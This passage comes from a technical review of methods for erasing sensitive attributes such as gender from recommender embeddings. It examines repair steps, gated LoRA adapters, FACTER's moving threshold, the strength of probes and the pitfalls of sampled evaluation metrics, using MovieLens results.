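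The method trains one set of embeddings for accuracy and another, debiased set to hide the attribute, then compares how the two rank the films a user has already watched. If a film ranks lower with the debiased embeddings, the method treats the user's link to it as sensitive and reduces that link's weight. (The paper's introduction states the test the other way round, but only this version makes sense.) Ana's romance went from first place to last when her first number became zero, so the method would reduce the weight of her link to it. The cartoon moved up, so her link to it would keep its full weight.

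A second rule masks individual dimensions of an embedding. The method also trains *biased* embeddings to predict the attribute as well as possible, then masks any dimension where a user's debiased embedding closely resembles the biased one. It then trains the embeddings from the original and altered graphs to agree with each other, so that the changes don't destroy too much information about taste.

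This method is more selective than deleting links at random, which breaks up the graph, but it can't separate gender from taste when one viewing reflects both, as Ana's romance viewings do. The test also depends on good debiased embeddings. If the first removal damaged their record of Ana's liking for cartoons, her cartoon viewings would fall in the ranking too, and the method would wrongly reduce their weight.

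Xu and colleagues report that their method improves fairness while maintaining accuracy. They measure fairness by demographic parity and by equal opportunity, which compares how often users with similar interests in different groups get suitable recommendations. Both measures assess the recommendations and don't test whether a probe could find sensitive information in the embedding.

Other researchers have added invented viewings to make the groups look more alike. Xin and colleagues tested one such method, FDA, with their clustered labels. On MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, NDCG@20 fell by 5% and the AUC for gender rose from 0.716 to 0.723. The labels were poor, so the invented viewings probably went to the wrong people.

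### Adding film knowledge to a language model's training data

Another option for language-model recommenders is to train them on facts about films as well as viewing histories. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recommend ten films when given a list of ten others. They then trained a second version with 7,683 additional questions and answers about the genres and plots of films. They also tried balancing the recommendation examples so that half came from women, or half from users aged 35 and over.

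None of these versions is designed to remove anything from the model's hidden vectors. The researchers measured how much Hit@10 differed between groups when the prompt mentioned no attribute, and how much a list changed when the prompt named one. *Overlap* is the number of films in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so 0.83 means roughly nine films out of ten stayed the same.

| Training data | Hit@10 | Gap between genders (points) | Gap between age groups (points) | Overlap when prompt names gender | Overlap when prompt names age |
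|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.47% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.831 | 0.820 |
| With film knowledge | 12.24% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.827 | 0.820 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | – | 0.38 | – | 0.831 |

Film knowledge lowered Hit@10 by 0.23 points, or about a dozen of the 4,995 test users. The gaps between groups narrowed, but the recommendation lists for neutral prompts and prompts that named an attribute did not become more similar. The model was therefore about as sensitive to a stated gender or age as before.

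Even the narrower gaps could be due to chance. The test included 1,375 women and 3,620 men, so the standard error of the gap between their hit rates is about 1 point. The standard error is nearly as large for the age groups. Every gap in the table is smaller than that or only slightly larger. Each version also comes from a single training run, and the version with film knowledge had 6% more training examples, which could itself have affected the results.

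The study didn't probe the model's hidden vectors, so it can't show whether film knowledge changed what they reveal about users. The small accuracy loss also can't be credited to separating taste from gender, since the model wasn't trained to separate them.

Balancing by gender did the clearest harm, lowering Hit@10 by 1.15 points (57 users) and worsening both the gap and the overlap. Goksu and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed, so each woman supplied about 36 on average and each man about 14. The extra examples came from the histories of the same 1,375 women and displaced examples from men, which may be why accuracy fell. Writing titles in the MovieLens style ("Matrix, The" instead of "The Matrix"), a choice unrelated to fairness, made a bigger difference than any of these changes, raising Hit@10 from 10.67% to 12.47%.

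## Repairing accuracy after removal

After removing an attribute, engineers can train the recommender further to recover some of the lost accuracy. This training may also restore the attribute, depending on what information it uses.

A repair step that receives only the cleaned embedding can't add information about the attribute. If two users have the same cleaned embedding, the repair gives both of them the same output, so it can't separate women from men where the cleaned embedding doesn't. In terms of mutual information,

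I(gender; repaired embedding) ≤ I(gender; cleaned embedding).

A repair step that also receives the user's original history has no such limit. For the film that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men like, the best gender-free embedding puts 20 women who like the film together with 20 men who don't. The history could let the repair step tell these two groups apart and predict their taste correctly, but that would also separate the women from the men.

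A safe repair can therefore recover only the avoidable loss. This loss often arises because the film vectors no longer fit the new user embeddings. In the earlier example with four users, orthogonal projection moved both cartoon fans to (1, 0) and the other two users to (−1, 0), so a film with vector (0, 1) scored 0 for everyone. Changing the film's vector to (1, 0) gives the fans a score of 1 and the others −1, without restoring information about gender.

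The repair must also apply the same rule to every user. If it trains separate parameters for each user, as matrix factorisation does, fitting them to the user's history can reintroduce information about gender.

### When removal was incomplete

The inequality limits the total information about gender, but a repair network can still make that information easier for a probe to find. In the later cartoon example, LEACE leaves women at 0.4 or −1.6 and men at −0.4 or 1.6, and a standard linear probe does no better than guessing. A repair network that received only this cleaned embedding could turn each number *t* into *t* − *t*³, which would make the result positive for every woman and negative for every man. The same linear probe would then be right every time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) describes the general effect, in which processing data can "create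 usable information" for an observer with limited computing power.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, prove a limit on how much a new predictor can bring back when the embedding still depends slightly on the attribute. They measure the dependence by distance covariance, which is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. For two groups that make up shares *p* and *q* of the users,

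gap between the groups' average scores ≤ M/(2*pq*) × distance covariance,

where M limits the predictor's complexity. A more complex repair can therefore turn the same small remnant into a larger gap.

They also tested this on data other than recommendations. They froze the cleaned embeddings and replaced the prediction layers with new ones trained only for accuracy. The gap in the table is the difference between groups, in percentage points, in how often the classifier predicts the correct category.

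| Task and sensitive attribute | Gap, no removal | Gap, after removal | Gap, new layers | Accuracy, after removal → new layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets, dialect | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 74.6% → 74.2% |
| Profession from biographies, gender | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 77.9% → 77.8% |
| Wavy hair in photographs, gender | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 80.1% → 79.5% |

Most of the fairness gain remained, but the gap widened a little in all three cases and on both of the other datasets. Accuracy didn't recover. The discarded layers had been trained together with the embedding, so there was probably little mismatch to repair.

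Fine-tuning a whole model is riskier because the model still processes the original inputs. In experiments for *AI Supply Chains* (2025), some later fine-tuning could undo a fairness constraint on the original model, no matter how strongly its developers had enforced it.

### Gated adapters

Cui and colleagues designed an "erase-then-repair" method for a recommender that has to hide several attributes. They built the recommender by adapting Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, in the style of *LLaRA* (2023), which combines text about items with patterns that a conventional recommender has learned from users' behaviour. In the *sequential* task, the prompt lists the films a user has watched. In the *direct* task, it gives only the user's number and a list of candidates.

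The repair uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

new weights = W + UV.

If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it has 4.2 million entries. At rank 8, U has eight columns and V has eight rows, so together they have only 32,768 entries. V compresses each embedding into eight numbers and U expands them again, so the addition can respond to at most eight directions in the embedding. According to *LoRA* (2021), the technique can cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

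The method of Cui and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each attribute *k*, fit a projector P*ₖ* using INLP on random Fourier features.
2. In each layer, average the hidden vectors of the whole prompt. An outer gate turns this average into one positive weight α*ₖ* per attribute, and the weights add up to 1.
3. Replace each hidden vector *h* with *h*\* = *h* − Σ α*ₖ*(*h* − P*ₖh*).
4. Add one LoRA update of rank 8 per attribute to the layer's output matrix O. An inner gate scales each update by a number β*ₖ* between 0 and 1, so the output is O*h*\* + Σ β*ₖ*U*ₖ*V*ₖh*\*.
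5. Train the gates and updates to predict the right item. After each pass through the data, measure leakage and refit the projectors if it is too high.

The LoRA updates in step 4 receive only *h*\*, so on their own they satisfy the condition for a safe repair. But the outer gate takes uncleaned vectors as input, and its weights can carry information about the user. For example, if there are only two attributes, the gate might give the gender projector a weight of 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men. The age projector would then get 0.1 for women and 0.9 for men, so women would keep 90% of their age signal and men would keep 10%. A probe could then infer gender from the size of the age signal. A second set of LoRA updates, of rank 32, also operates on uncleaned vectors to adapt the attention layers to the task.

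The training loss does not penalise leakage, so the check in step 5 is the only safeguard against it. Cui and colleagues interpret a large α*ₖ* as a sign that attribute *k* still leaks, but a gate trained only for accuracy should give the most weight to whichever projector harms recommendations least. *LEGO* also uses mixing weights that add up to 1, but it sets them to minimise estimated leakage.

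Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024) did train an earlier gated adapter against leakage, in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*. The adapter multiplies each number in a hidden vector by a gate value between 0 and 1. They trained the gates both to perform the task and to defeat a classifier that predicts the attribute. An operator can then set the adapter's strength by hand. For example, a gate value of 0.12 at full strength becomes 0.49 at half strength and 1 when the adapter is off. On classification tasks such as recognising professions and hate speech, the adapter hid attributes better than comparable methods and mostly preserved accuracy. They didn't test it on recommendations.

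### Removing three attributes cost less than removing one

Cui and colleagues measured leakage with a two-layer neural probe. For each category of an attribute, they calculated the probe's AUC for telling members from everyone else. They then averaged the distances of these AUCs from 0.5. The table gives leakage in percentage points. The column for one attribute includes only leakage of the attribute that was removed.

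| | Nothing removed | One attribute removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Films, sequential** | | | |
| Hit@1 | 58.03% | 38.16–39.69% | 56.08% |
| Leakage | 17.8 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.17 |
| **Films, direct** | | | |
| Hit@1 | 45.20% | 34.60–37.14% | 43.20% |
| Leakage | 19.7 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.78 |
| **Insurance, direct** | | | |
| Hit@1 | 57.66% | 54.23–56.08% | 57.37% |
| Leakage | 5.5 | 0.5–1.9 | 0.13 |

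The film attributes are gender, age and occupation, and the insurance attributes are marital status, age and occupation. (The published average for untouched direct film recommendations is 16.4, but the three figures behind it average 19.7.)

On the sequential task, removing any one attribute reduced Hit@1 by about a third, while removing all three reduced it by only 3%. As with UP5, the attributes themselves can't explain this difference, because removing all three includes removing each one. The difference must come from how the method handled the two cases.

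The recovery is also less consistent on Hit@3 and Hit@10 than on Hit@1. In the direct film task, Hit@3 was 60.20% before removal, 46.57 to 49.35% with one attribute removed, and 49.42% with all three removed. Hit@10 was 73.01% after removing gender and 66.06% after removing all three.

### The comparison with UP5

On the insurance data, the rival method UP5 has a Hit@1 of 81.03 to 82.53%, compared with 54.23 to 57.37% for Cui and colleagues' method. UP5 has the higher Hit@1 in every row of their table, but they mention only marital status, which they call "the sole UP5 lead". UP5 also has a slightly higher Hit@3 when all three attributes are removed.

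This lead says little about removal, because it existed beforehand. In the original experiments by Hua and colleagues, UP5's backbone, P5, had a Hit@1 of 82.53% before any removal. Their insurance results for age and for occupation match those of the untouched model exactly, in both accuracy and leakage, so the prompts may not have changed anything. On films, Cui and colleagues had the better backbone, with a sequential Hit@1 of 58.03% compared with 30.34% for P5. It is more informative to compare each method with its own starting point:

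| Change in Hit@1 | Cui and colleagues | UP5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Films, sequential** | | |
| Gender | −32% | −12% |
| Age | −34% | +3% |
| Occupation | −34% | +4% |
| All three | −3% | Not tested |
| **Films, direct** | | |
| Gender | −18% | −20% |
| Age | −18% | +3% |
| Occupation | −23% | +2% |
| All three | −4% | −2% |
| **Insurance, direct** | | |
| Marital status | −6% | −2% |
| Age | −4% | 0% |
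| Occupation | −3% | 0% |
| All three | −0.5% | −1.1% |

UP5 lost less accuracy in nine of the eleven comparisons. But its prompts also received extra training for accuracy, and it left more leakage in some cases, so it isn't necessarily the better method. The leakage figures aren't strictly comparable, because Hua and colleagues used a seven-layer probe.

### Projectors at part strength

The outer gate may explain why removing three attributes cost so little. Because its weights add up to 1, the formula in step 3 simplifies to

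*h*\* = Σ α*ₖ*P*ₖh*.

A weighted average of separately cleaned copies can bring each attribute back. With only one attribute, the weight must be 1, so its projector acts at full strength. With three equally weighted attributes, each projector acts at one-third strength. If the attributes' directions are at right angles, two thirds of each signal remains, and a probe can still detect it.

The same problem arises with unequal weights. For fixed weights and true orthogonal projectors,

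*h* · *h*\* = Σ α*ₖ*|P*ₖh*|².

If *h*\* is zero, every term on the right must be zero, so every projector deletes *h* completely. If the projectors have no deleted direction in common, the map sends only the zero vector to zero. It is then invertible, and a probe could recover the original embedding by reversing it.

Cui and colleagues point out that the map usually keeps its full rank and present this as an advantage because it avoids a "catastrophic loss of expressivity". But a full-rank map keeps all the information about gender as well as taste. Holstege and colleagues similarly criticize earlier methods that protected task information by giving up the guarantee against linear probes.

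The LoRA updates could then finish undoing the removal. Three updates of rank 8 can together respond to up to 24 directions. If the three projectors delete no more than 24 directions in total, the updates have enough capacity to cancel a fixed gate exactly. Training for accuracy would favor this wherever the deleted directions help predict films.

This is an inference from the formulas, and Cui and colleagues didn't test it. The results have at least one other explanation. The paper introduces the gated adapter to handle several attributes and doesn't say clearly whether the single-attribute experiments also used it. If those experiments used projection alone, the rise from about 39% to 56% could come from the LoRA updates, and some of it could be genuine repair.

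### The projector is not always a projector

Even at full strength, P*ₖ* may not delete anything. Cui and colleagues keep only the block of the larger INLP matrix that acts on the original embedding. In general this block isn't a projector, although they argue that it is.

Take an embedding with one original number and one random feature, and a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8). The projector that deletes the probe's direction is

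| | Original number | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Original number** | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| **Random feature** | −0.48 | 0.36 |

The block for the original number is 0.64, so it shrinks the number by 36%. It isn't a projector, because in one dimension a projector can only multiply by 0 or 1. At one-third strength, the block would shrink the number by 12%.

The published proof derives A² = A − BBᵀ for the block A, where B is the block linking the original numbers to the random features. Its conclusion that A² = A therefore holds only if B is zero. But the random features were added so that probes could combine them with the original numbers, and B is generally not zero when they do.

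The projector may also be applied in the wrong place. Cui and colleagues fit it to a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, but in every layer the adapter applies it to the vectors of individual words and item numbers, in which gender may lie along different directions.

### Leakage closer to zero than chance allows

The low leakage is the best evidence that the method erased the attributes. If gender were still easy to predict after joint removal, the probe should have detected it. But the leakage is so low that it raises doubts about the probe.

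Even if an embedding contained no information about gender, a probe tested on all 6,040 MovieLens-1M users would typically have an AUC about 0.7 points (0.007) above or below 0.5 by chance. For rare occupations, the gap would typically be several points. But the reported gap averaged 0.17 points across gender, seven age bands and 21 occupations, and 0.0 points across the seven age bands in the direct task.

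The probe probably learned almost nothing, as may also have happened with UP5, where the AUC was exactly 0.500. Either there was nothing to learn, or the signal had become very small and the probe couldn't magnify it because its training was too short or penalised large weights too heavily. Successive layers could shrink the signal this much without removing any information.

### Experiments that would settle it

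Cui and colleagues don't report results for projection without the repair, or for full-strength projections of all three attributes. A few further experiments on the same backbone could show whether they repaired accuracy or never removed the information:

| Experiment | If repair works | If removal was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all three attributes' directions completely, then train the same LoRA updates | Hit@1 stays near 56% | Hit@1 falls to about 39% or lower |
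| Remove only gender, with its projector at one-third strength | Hit@1 stays near 39% | Hit@1 rises towards 56% |
| Remove all three attributes with the gate but without the LoRA updates | Hit@1 falls well below 56% | Hit@1 stays near 56% |
| Try to reconstruct the original embedding from *h*\* | The deleted directions stay lost | A simple map recovers them |

The first experiment is the most direct because the LoRA updates would have to work without the deleted directions. For a clean test, the gates and other adapters must also receive only cleaned vectors, and the deletion must use true projectors.

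As a control, training the same adapters without any projector would show how much accuracy comes from extra training alone. Researchers should also measure leakage before and after the repair with several new probes. They should rescale the embeddings first so that small signals count as much as large ones. To confirm that the probes work, they could add a faint gender signal and check that the probes find it.

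### Other ways to repair or protect accuracy

Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, tested a simpler version of erasing and then retraining on photographs of faces. They trained a LoRA update to recognise gender, subtracted it from the model and trained another update for the main task. They found "no clear benefit". When the task was to judge whether someone was over 40, accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training, and the gap between men and women in how often the model answered yes was 20.9 points, compared with 20.4. One possible reason is that the second update was still trained on the original photographs and could relearn the same cues.

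A penalty that keeps the task update unrelated to the gender update during training worked better. (As printed, the penalty is smallest when the two updates align, which is presumably a mistake.) For recognising baldness, it cut the gap between the shares of bald men and bald women correctly identified from 43 percentage points to 2, and raised balanced accuracy from 96.2% to 98.4%. However, the model labelled very few women bald, so the gap probably depends on a handful of photographs. The penalty made almost no difference for judging age.

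*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) also constrains the repair. After an initial training stage that exposes the directions of several known biases, it fine-tunes an image classifier with a penalty on gradients that would move the features back towards those directions. The penalty has a fixed weight of 0.01 and only discourages such movement, so training can still use a bias direction that improves accuracy enough, even though the paper describes the result as "provable invariance".

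Another option is to protect accuracy during removal. Li, Zheng and colleagues do this after the recommender is trained, using a loss with one term for hiding the attribute and another for recommendation quality. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* instead looks for training examples that contribute to unfairness, while trying to spare those that matter for accuracy. It estimates how each example influenced the model and subtracts the influence of the selected ones in a single step.

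With gender as the attribute on MovieLens-1M, this raised Hit@5 from 2.20% to 2.26%, or three more hits in 5,000 test cases. But the difference between women's and men's recommendations barely changed, from 0.1551 to 0.1550, so the method may have preserved accuracy mainly because it changed so little. The same experiment included UP5's method on the same backbone, a comparison missing from Cui and colleagues' work. UP5's method lowered Hit@5 by 10% and increased the gender difference to 0.1813.

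Repair is more common in methods that delete particular interactions from a recommender, for example when a user withdraws consent. *Obliviate* (2026) reverses the influence of the deleted interactions, then trains the model to match its earlier behaviour on the remaining data. One of the methods in *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of deletion, adds noise to the model, then repairs it to a limited extent using the remaining data.

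These repairs would be much riskier after removing an attribute such as gender than after removing particular interactions. The remaining data no longer contain the removed interactions, but every remaining history still reflects its user's gender, and so does the original model's behaviour on those histories. Training the cleaned model to match that behaviour would reward recovering the gender signal wherever this helps reproduce the old recommendations.

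## How far the reported losses and recoveries can be trusted

Most figures for the accuracy lost by removing sensitive information, or recovered afterward, come from the researchers who proposed the method. Other researchers can get very different results when they run the same method.

### Fairness gains that came from a moving threshold

FACTER (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) is a method for making a language-model recommender fairer by editing its prompt. It removes nothing from the model's hidden vectors, and its prompts state each user's gender, age and occupation. On MovieLens-1M, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram reported that violations of their fairness rule fell from 112 to 5, while NDCG@10 fell only from 0.458 to 0.445.

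Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the method, which works as follows:

1. Score each recommendation by its distance from what the user actually chose, plus 0.7 times its largest distance from the recommendations for users with similar histories but different attributes.
2. Set a threshold that about 90% of the scores on calibration data fall below.
3. Count any new score above the threshold as a violation. If the same group and genre recur in at least three recent violations, add an instruction to the prompt, such as to avoid romance films for women.
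4. After each violation, change the threshold to 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the violating score.

A violating score is above the threshold by definition, so step 4 can only raise the threshold. For example, a threshold of 1.40 and a violating score of 1.70 give a new threshold of 1.415. Violations can therefore become rarer even if the recommendations don't change.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues counted violations both ways and added a baseline missing from the FACTER paper, a fixed instruction telling the model to ignore demographics and avoid stereotypes. The model named ten films from memory in the open task and ranked 40 candidates in the other. The last column shows how much the recommendations changed when the researchers altered the attributes in the prompt, so lower is better.

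| Task and prompt | NDCG@10 | Violations, fixed threshold | Violations, moving threshold | Sensitivity to attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | | | | |
| Neutral | 0.035 | 42.7 | – | 0.667 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.030 | 41.0 | – | 0.683 |
| FACTER | 0.029 | 35.3 | 9.0 | 0.702 |
| **40 candidates** | | | | |
| Neutral | 0.466 | 61.3 | – | 0.533 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.456 | 55.7 | – | 0.534 |
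| FACTER | 0.438 | 60.3 | 7.7 | 0.553 |

Most of FACTER's improvement disappears when the threshold stays fixed. The remaining improvement is about as large as the variation between runs. With Llama 2 7B instead of Llama 3 8B, fixed-threshold violations rose from 45.3 to 60.0. FACTER also made the recommendations slightly more sensitive to the stated attributes. Its rules may be the cause, since an instruction to avoid romance films for women makes the list depend on gender.

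The reproduction's case against the added instructions also has a weakness. The average score of the violating cases rose from 1.49 to 1.70 over three passes through the test data, which Miró López-Feliu and colleagues take as a sign that the instructions fail. But if they used the moving threshold to select these cases, some rise was inevitable, because only the worst cases exceed a higher threshold.

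The gap in NDCG@10, 0.029 against the original 0.445, probably comes in part from counting different films as correct. The original paper implies that each user had one correct film, and its published code works that way. But the paper's reported NDCG@10 is higher than its Recall@10 of 0.389, which is impossible with one correct film, because a hit then adds 1 to recall and at most 1 to NDCG. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues therefore used each user's next ten films. They acknowledge that a more generous choice of correct films could have produced higher scores, so they haven't shown that the original figures are wrong. The open task is also hard, and only 72 to 75% of the titles the models produced matched a film in the catalogue.

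The relative loss is easier to compare. FACTER lowered NDCG@10 by 3% in the original paper, by 17% in the open reproduction and by 6% with candidate lists. The 6% may understate the loss, because a random order would score 0.25 on average if ten of the 40 candidates are correct. On that assumption, FACTER lost 13% of the neutral prompt's advantage over chance. On Amazon film reviews, it lost no accuracy with candidate lists.

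### One method, two verdicts

The reported losses differ even more for AdvXMultVAE, which trains one adversary per attribute. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* reports that hiding gender and age on MovieLens-1M reduced NDCG@10 by 2 to 3%. *LEGO* reports that the same method, on the same backbone and dataset, cut Hit@10 from 9.20% to 4.43%, a loss of 52%.

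Stronger removal doesn't explain the larger loss. When only gender had to go, the original experiments removed 54% of the leakage above chance for a 2.5% loss of NDCG@10. LEGO's version removed 38% and lost 49% of Hit@10. Other differences between the experiments are more promising:

| | Original study | LEGO's test |
|---|---|---|
| Test users | New to the recommender | Also used in training |
| Films to predict | Part of each test user's history | Each user's most recent film |
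| Passes through the training data | 200 | 20 |
| Weights on hiding attributes (λ) | 36 combinations | 600 throughout |

The original test is probably the easier of the two. It follows the protocol of Ganhör and colleagues, who hid a fifth of each test user's films, or about 33 for someone with an average history. A list of films that nearly everyone has seen will contain several of those 33, so a recommender can lose much of its information about individual tastes and still score well. Such a list is less likely to include the right film when the test is to predict one particular film. If so, the original 2 to 3% underestimates what users lose.

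LEGO's figure may err in the other direction, because its adversaries look poorly tuned. The original researchers chose values of λ in the hundreds because MultVAE's recommendation loss differed greatly in size from the classifiers' losses. LEGO's researchers used 600 for all three backbones, even though their recommendation losses have different scales. This may be why hiding gender halved accuracy with the graph backbone but not with the neural one. Twenty training passes may also be too few for MultVAE to recover from the early disruption such strong adversaries cause, though nobody has tested this.

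Adversarial training also gave inconsistent results from run to run. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, after adversarial training of the graph backbone, the probe's balanced accuracy for gender averaged 54.8% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points. The average is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a spread that wide means some runs ended far from it.

Scoring one set of trained models on both tests would check this directly. If the original models also lost half of their Hit@10 when predicting a single recent film, the metric would be the main cause. If they lost a few percent, the main cause would be LEGO's tuning. Until someone does this, LEGO's average loss of 30% for joint adversaries is stronger evidence about its own implementation than about the approach in general.

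Studies may compute a metric differently even when they use the same name for it. For the unmodified MultVAE on MovieLens-1M, Ganhör and colleagues report an NDCG@10 of 0.621 and a Recall@10 of 0.596. The AdvXMultVAE study, from an overlapping team, reports a nearly identical NDCG@10 of 0.627 but a Recall@10 of 0.082. The two studies probably use different denominators for recall. Ten recommendations can cover at most about 30% of 33 hidden films, so 0.596 suggests that Ganhör and colleagues divide by ten whenever a user has more than ten hidden films. Comparing the two recall figures directly would make one model look about seven times better than the other.

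Small test sets add another uncertainty. On MovieLens-100K, hiding gender with LEGO lowered MultVAE's Hit@10 from 16.40% to 15.83%, which means about five fewer users got a hit. Repeating the run ten times averages out the randomness of training, but every run tests the same 943 users.

### Ranking against 99 random films

Many researchers rank the hidden film against about 100 random films, which is faster than ranking it against the whole catalogue. Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that this sampling can reverse which of two recommenders scores higher, even when the scores are averaged over many samples.

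Suppose a catalogue has 3,706 films, as MovieLens-1M does in LEGO's tests. Recommender A ranks the hidden film 5th for a tenth of users and 1,500th for the rest. Recommender B ranks it 200th for every user.

| | Hit@10, whole catalogue | Hit@10, with 99 random films |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10% | 10% |
| Recommender B | 0% | 96% |

Recommender B never ranks the hidden film high enough for a user to see it. But on average only about five of the 99 random films rank above the hidden film, so it nearly always reaches the top ten of the 100-film sample. That corresponds roughly to the top 370 of the full catalogue.

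A removal method could therefore push the hidden film from 5th place to 100th, and Hit@10 on the sample would hardly change. NDCG@10 would reflect some of the damage, but sampling also makes it less sensitive to the top of the list. Krichene and Rendle found that the metrics differ less from one another as the sample shrinks. In the extreme case of one random film, they measure only how often the hidden film ranks above it.

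Much of the evidence on removal comes from tests that rank a sample of films rather than the whole catalogue. Li, Chen and colleagues; Hua and colleagues; AFRL; and Li, Zheng and colleagues all ranked the right film among roughly 100 candidates. Feng and colleagues and LEGO used the whole catalogue. A 4% loss in one kind of test can't be compared with a 4% loss in the other, and there is no fixed correction, because sampling can exaggerate a loss as well as understate it. For example, if removal mainly disturbs the ranking of films far down the list, the sampled score falls even though users would see no difference.

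Later work mostly supports the warning. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) compared several experimental choices and found that sampling changed the order of the algorithms the most. Larger samples gave results closer to those from the full ranking. The paper advises against using sampled metrics on small datasets, which would include the MovieLens sets.

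The evaluation method changes the ranking of models in some comparisons but not in others. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) describes earlier experiments on MovieLens-1M in which the ranking of three matrix-factorisation models depended on the evaluation method, and another experiment in which the ranking of two models stayed the same. It also describes corrected metrics that gave a stable ranking at smaller sample sizes.

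*Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) reports that even the best estimator used for correction may fail to recover accurate results for the top of the list. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) explains that a sample is usually too coarse when the list is short, and proposes adapting the sample as the test proceeds. It also considers sampling users and ranking the full catalogue for each, which keeps the average unbiased.

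The simplest way to make most removal studies on MovieLens-1M more comparable is to rank every film for every user instead of a sample. This takes about 22 million scores, which a model based on dot products can compute easily. It is harder for a language model that reads the candidates in its prompt, so those results will probably remain the least comparable.

### Probes that resemble the adversary

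Accuracy figures mean little if the recommender still encodes the sensitive attribute, and weak probes make removal look more complete than it is. The AdvXMultVAE experiments used the same architecture, a network with one intermediate layer, for both the probe and the adversaries. Training a recommender to hide the attribute from one such network also helps somewhat to hide it from another. Even so, new probes detected gender information that Adv-MultVAE's training adversary had not.

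LEGO's probe penalises large weights with a strength of 1.0, which is 10,000 times the default in the software the researchers used. The probe could still predict gender from the original embeddings. But if removal only shrinks the gender signal, for instance by averaging several cleaned copies, the heavy penalty makes it hard for the probe to magnify what is left.

Cerrato and colleagues show how much a more thorough search can find. They tested eight methods for hiding attributes on six standard fairness datasets, with tasks such as predicting income or reoffending. For every method, dataset and strength of removal, they ran software that tries many kinds of classifier, tunes them and keeps the best. They ran about 110,000 such searches in total.

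The search predicted the sensitive attribute only about as well as chance for methods that add randomness to the representation or round it coarsely, once removal was strong enough. It often did well above chance for the other methods, including adversarial training by gradient reversal, in some cases at every removal strength. The adversarial method treated the groups roughly equally in its decisions on the COMPAS reoffending data, but its representation still revealed the sensitive attribute.

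None of these datasets involves recommendation, so the results don't show how much leakage the recommender studies missed, but they do suggest which methods to suspect. MultVAE adds random noise to the embedding during training, but in the AdvXMultVAE study this noise was switched off for the probe. The probe received the encoder's direct output, so the noise offers no protection there.

In another respect, the probes are too strong. LEGO's probe is given the user embeddings and is trained on the true attributes of 80% of the users. An outsider who sees only a few recommendation lists has much less information. The probe's accuracy is a reasonable guide to what the operator's own system could exploit, but it probably overstates what an outsider could learn.

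### Who bears the loss

Low leakage from the embedding doesn't guarantee similar recommendations across groups, because recommenders usually leave out films a user has already watched. Suppose removal went so far that every user had the same embedding and therefore the same scores. Even a perfect probe of the embedding couldn't detect gender, but women who had seen most of the popular romances would still get lists with fewer romances than men would.

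Low leakage also doesn't show that the recommendations serve each group equally well. Adv-MultVAE lost 4.5% of its NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M, averaged over all users. If women and men started with equal scores and men lost nothing, women would have lost 16%, because they make up 28% of the users. The published average would be the same if both groups had lost 4.5%.

In theory, a method that minimises total error tends to put unavoidable errors on the smaller group, but training choices can change this. Ganhör and colleagues repeated women's histories until both genders supplied equally many examples, so errors on women counted as much as errors on men. The AdvXMultVAE study balanced only the gender classifier's loss, so men's histories still dominated the recommendation loss. Women may therefore have lost more accuracy than men in that study, but its results table gives a single NDCG figure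 for all users. The researchers could check this without retraining, because they already had each user's score for their significance tests.

A recommender can score higher for men than for women even if it predicts both groups' tastes equally well, because a list of ten is more likely to contain a hidden item when more items are hidden. Men in MovieLens-1M rated 174 films on average and women 144, so hiding a fifth leaves about 35 films to find for a man and 29 for a woman. In the music data of Ganhör and colleagues, the figures are 31 and 20. Vassøy and Langseth note that error rates for recommendation lists generally depend heavily on the fixed length of the list and on how many correct items each user has. It is safer to compare each group's scores before and after removal than to compare the groups with each other.

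That comparison also needs enough data. With one hidden film per user and a Hit@10 of about 9%, the standard error of the hit rate for 1,709 women is 0.7 percentage points. A 16% relative loss would lower the hit rate by 1.4 points, only twice the standard error. Testing the same women before and after removal reduces the noise, and hiding more films per user would reduce it further.

Ma and colleagues distinguish tests of whether recommendations change with an attribute from tests of whether the change harms anyone. Removal studies need both, because making two groups' lists more alike may harm one group much more than the other. But testing for harm requires good estimates of what users want, and removal studies usually derive those estimates from recorded choices.

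### Recorded choices and live users

Researchers still use film ratings from 2000 partly because the alternatives have serious problems. The LEGO paper left out LFM-2b, the source of much of the evidence on music, because licence issues meant it could no longer be downloaded. Anyone without an old copy can't rerun those experiments. The paper used the short-video dataset KuaiSAR instead, but its user attributes are anonymous codes, so nobody can tell what trait the methods were hiding.

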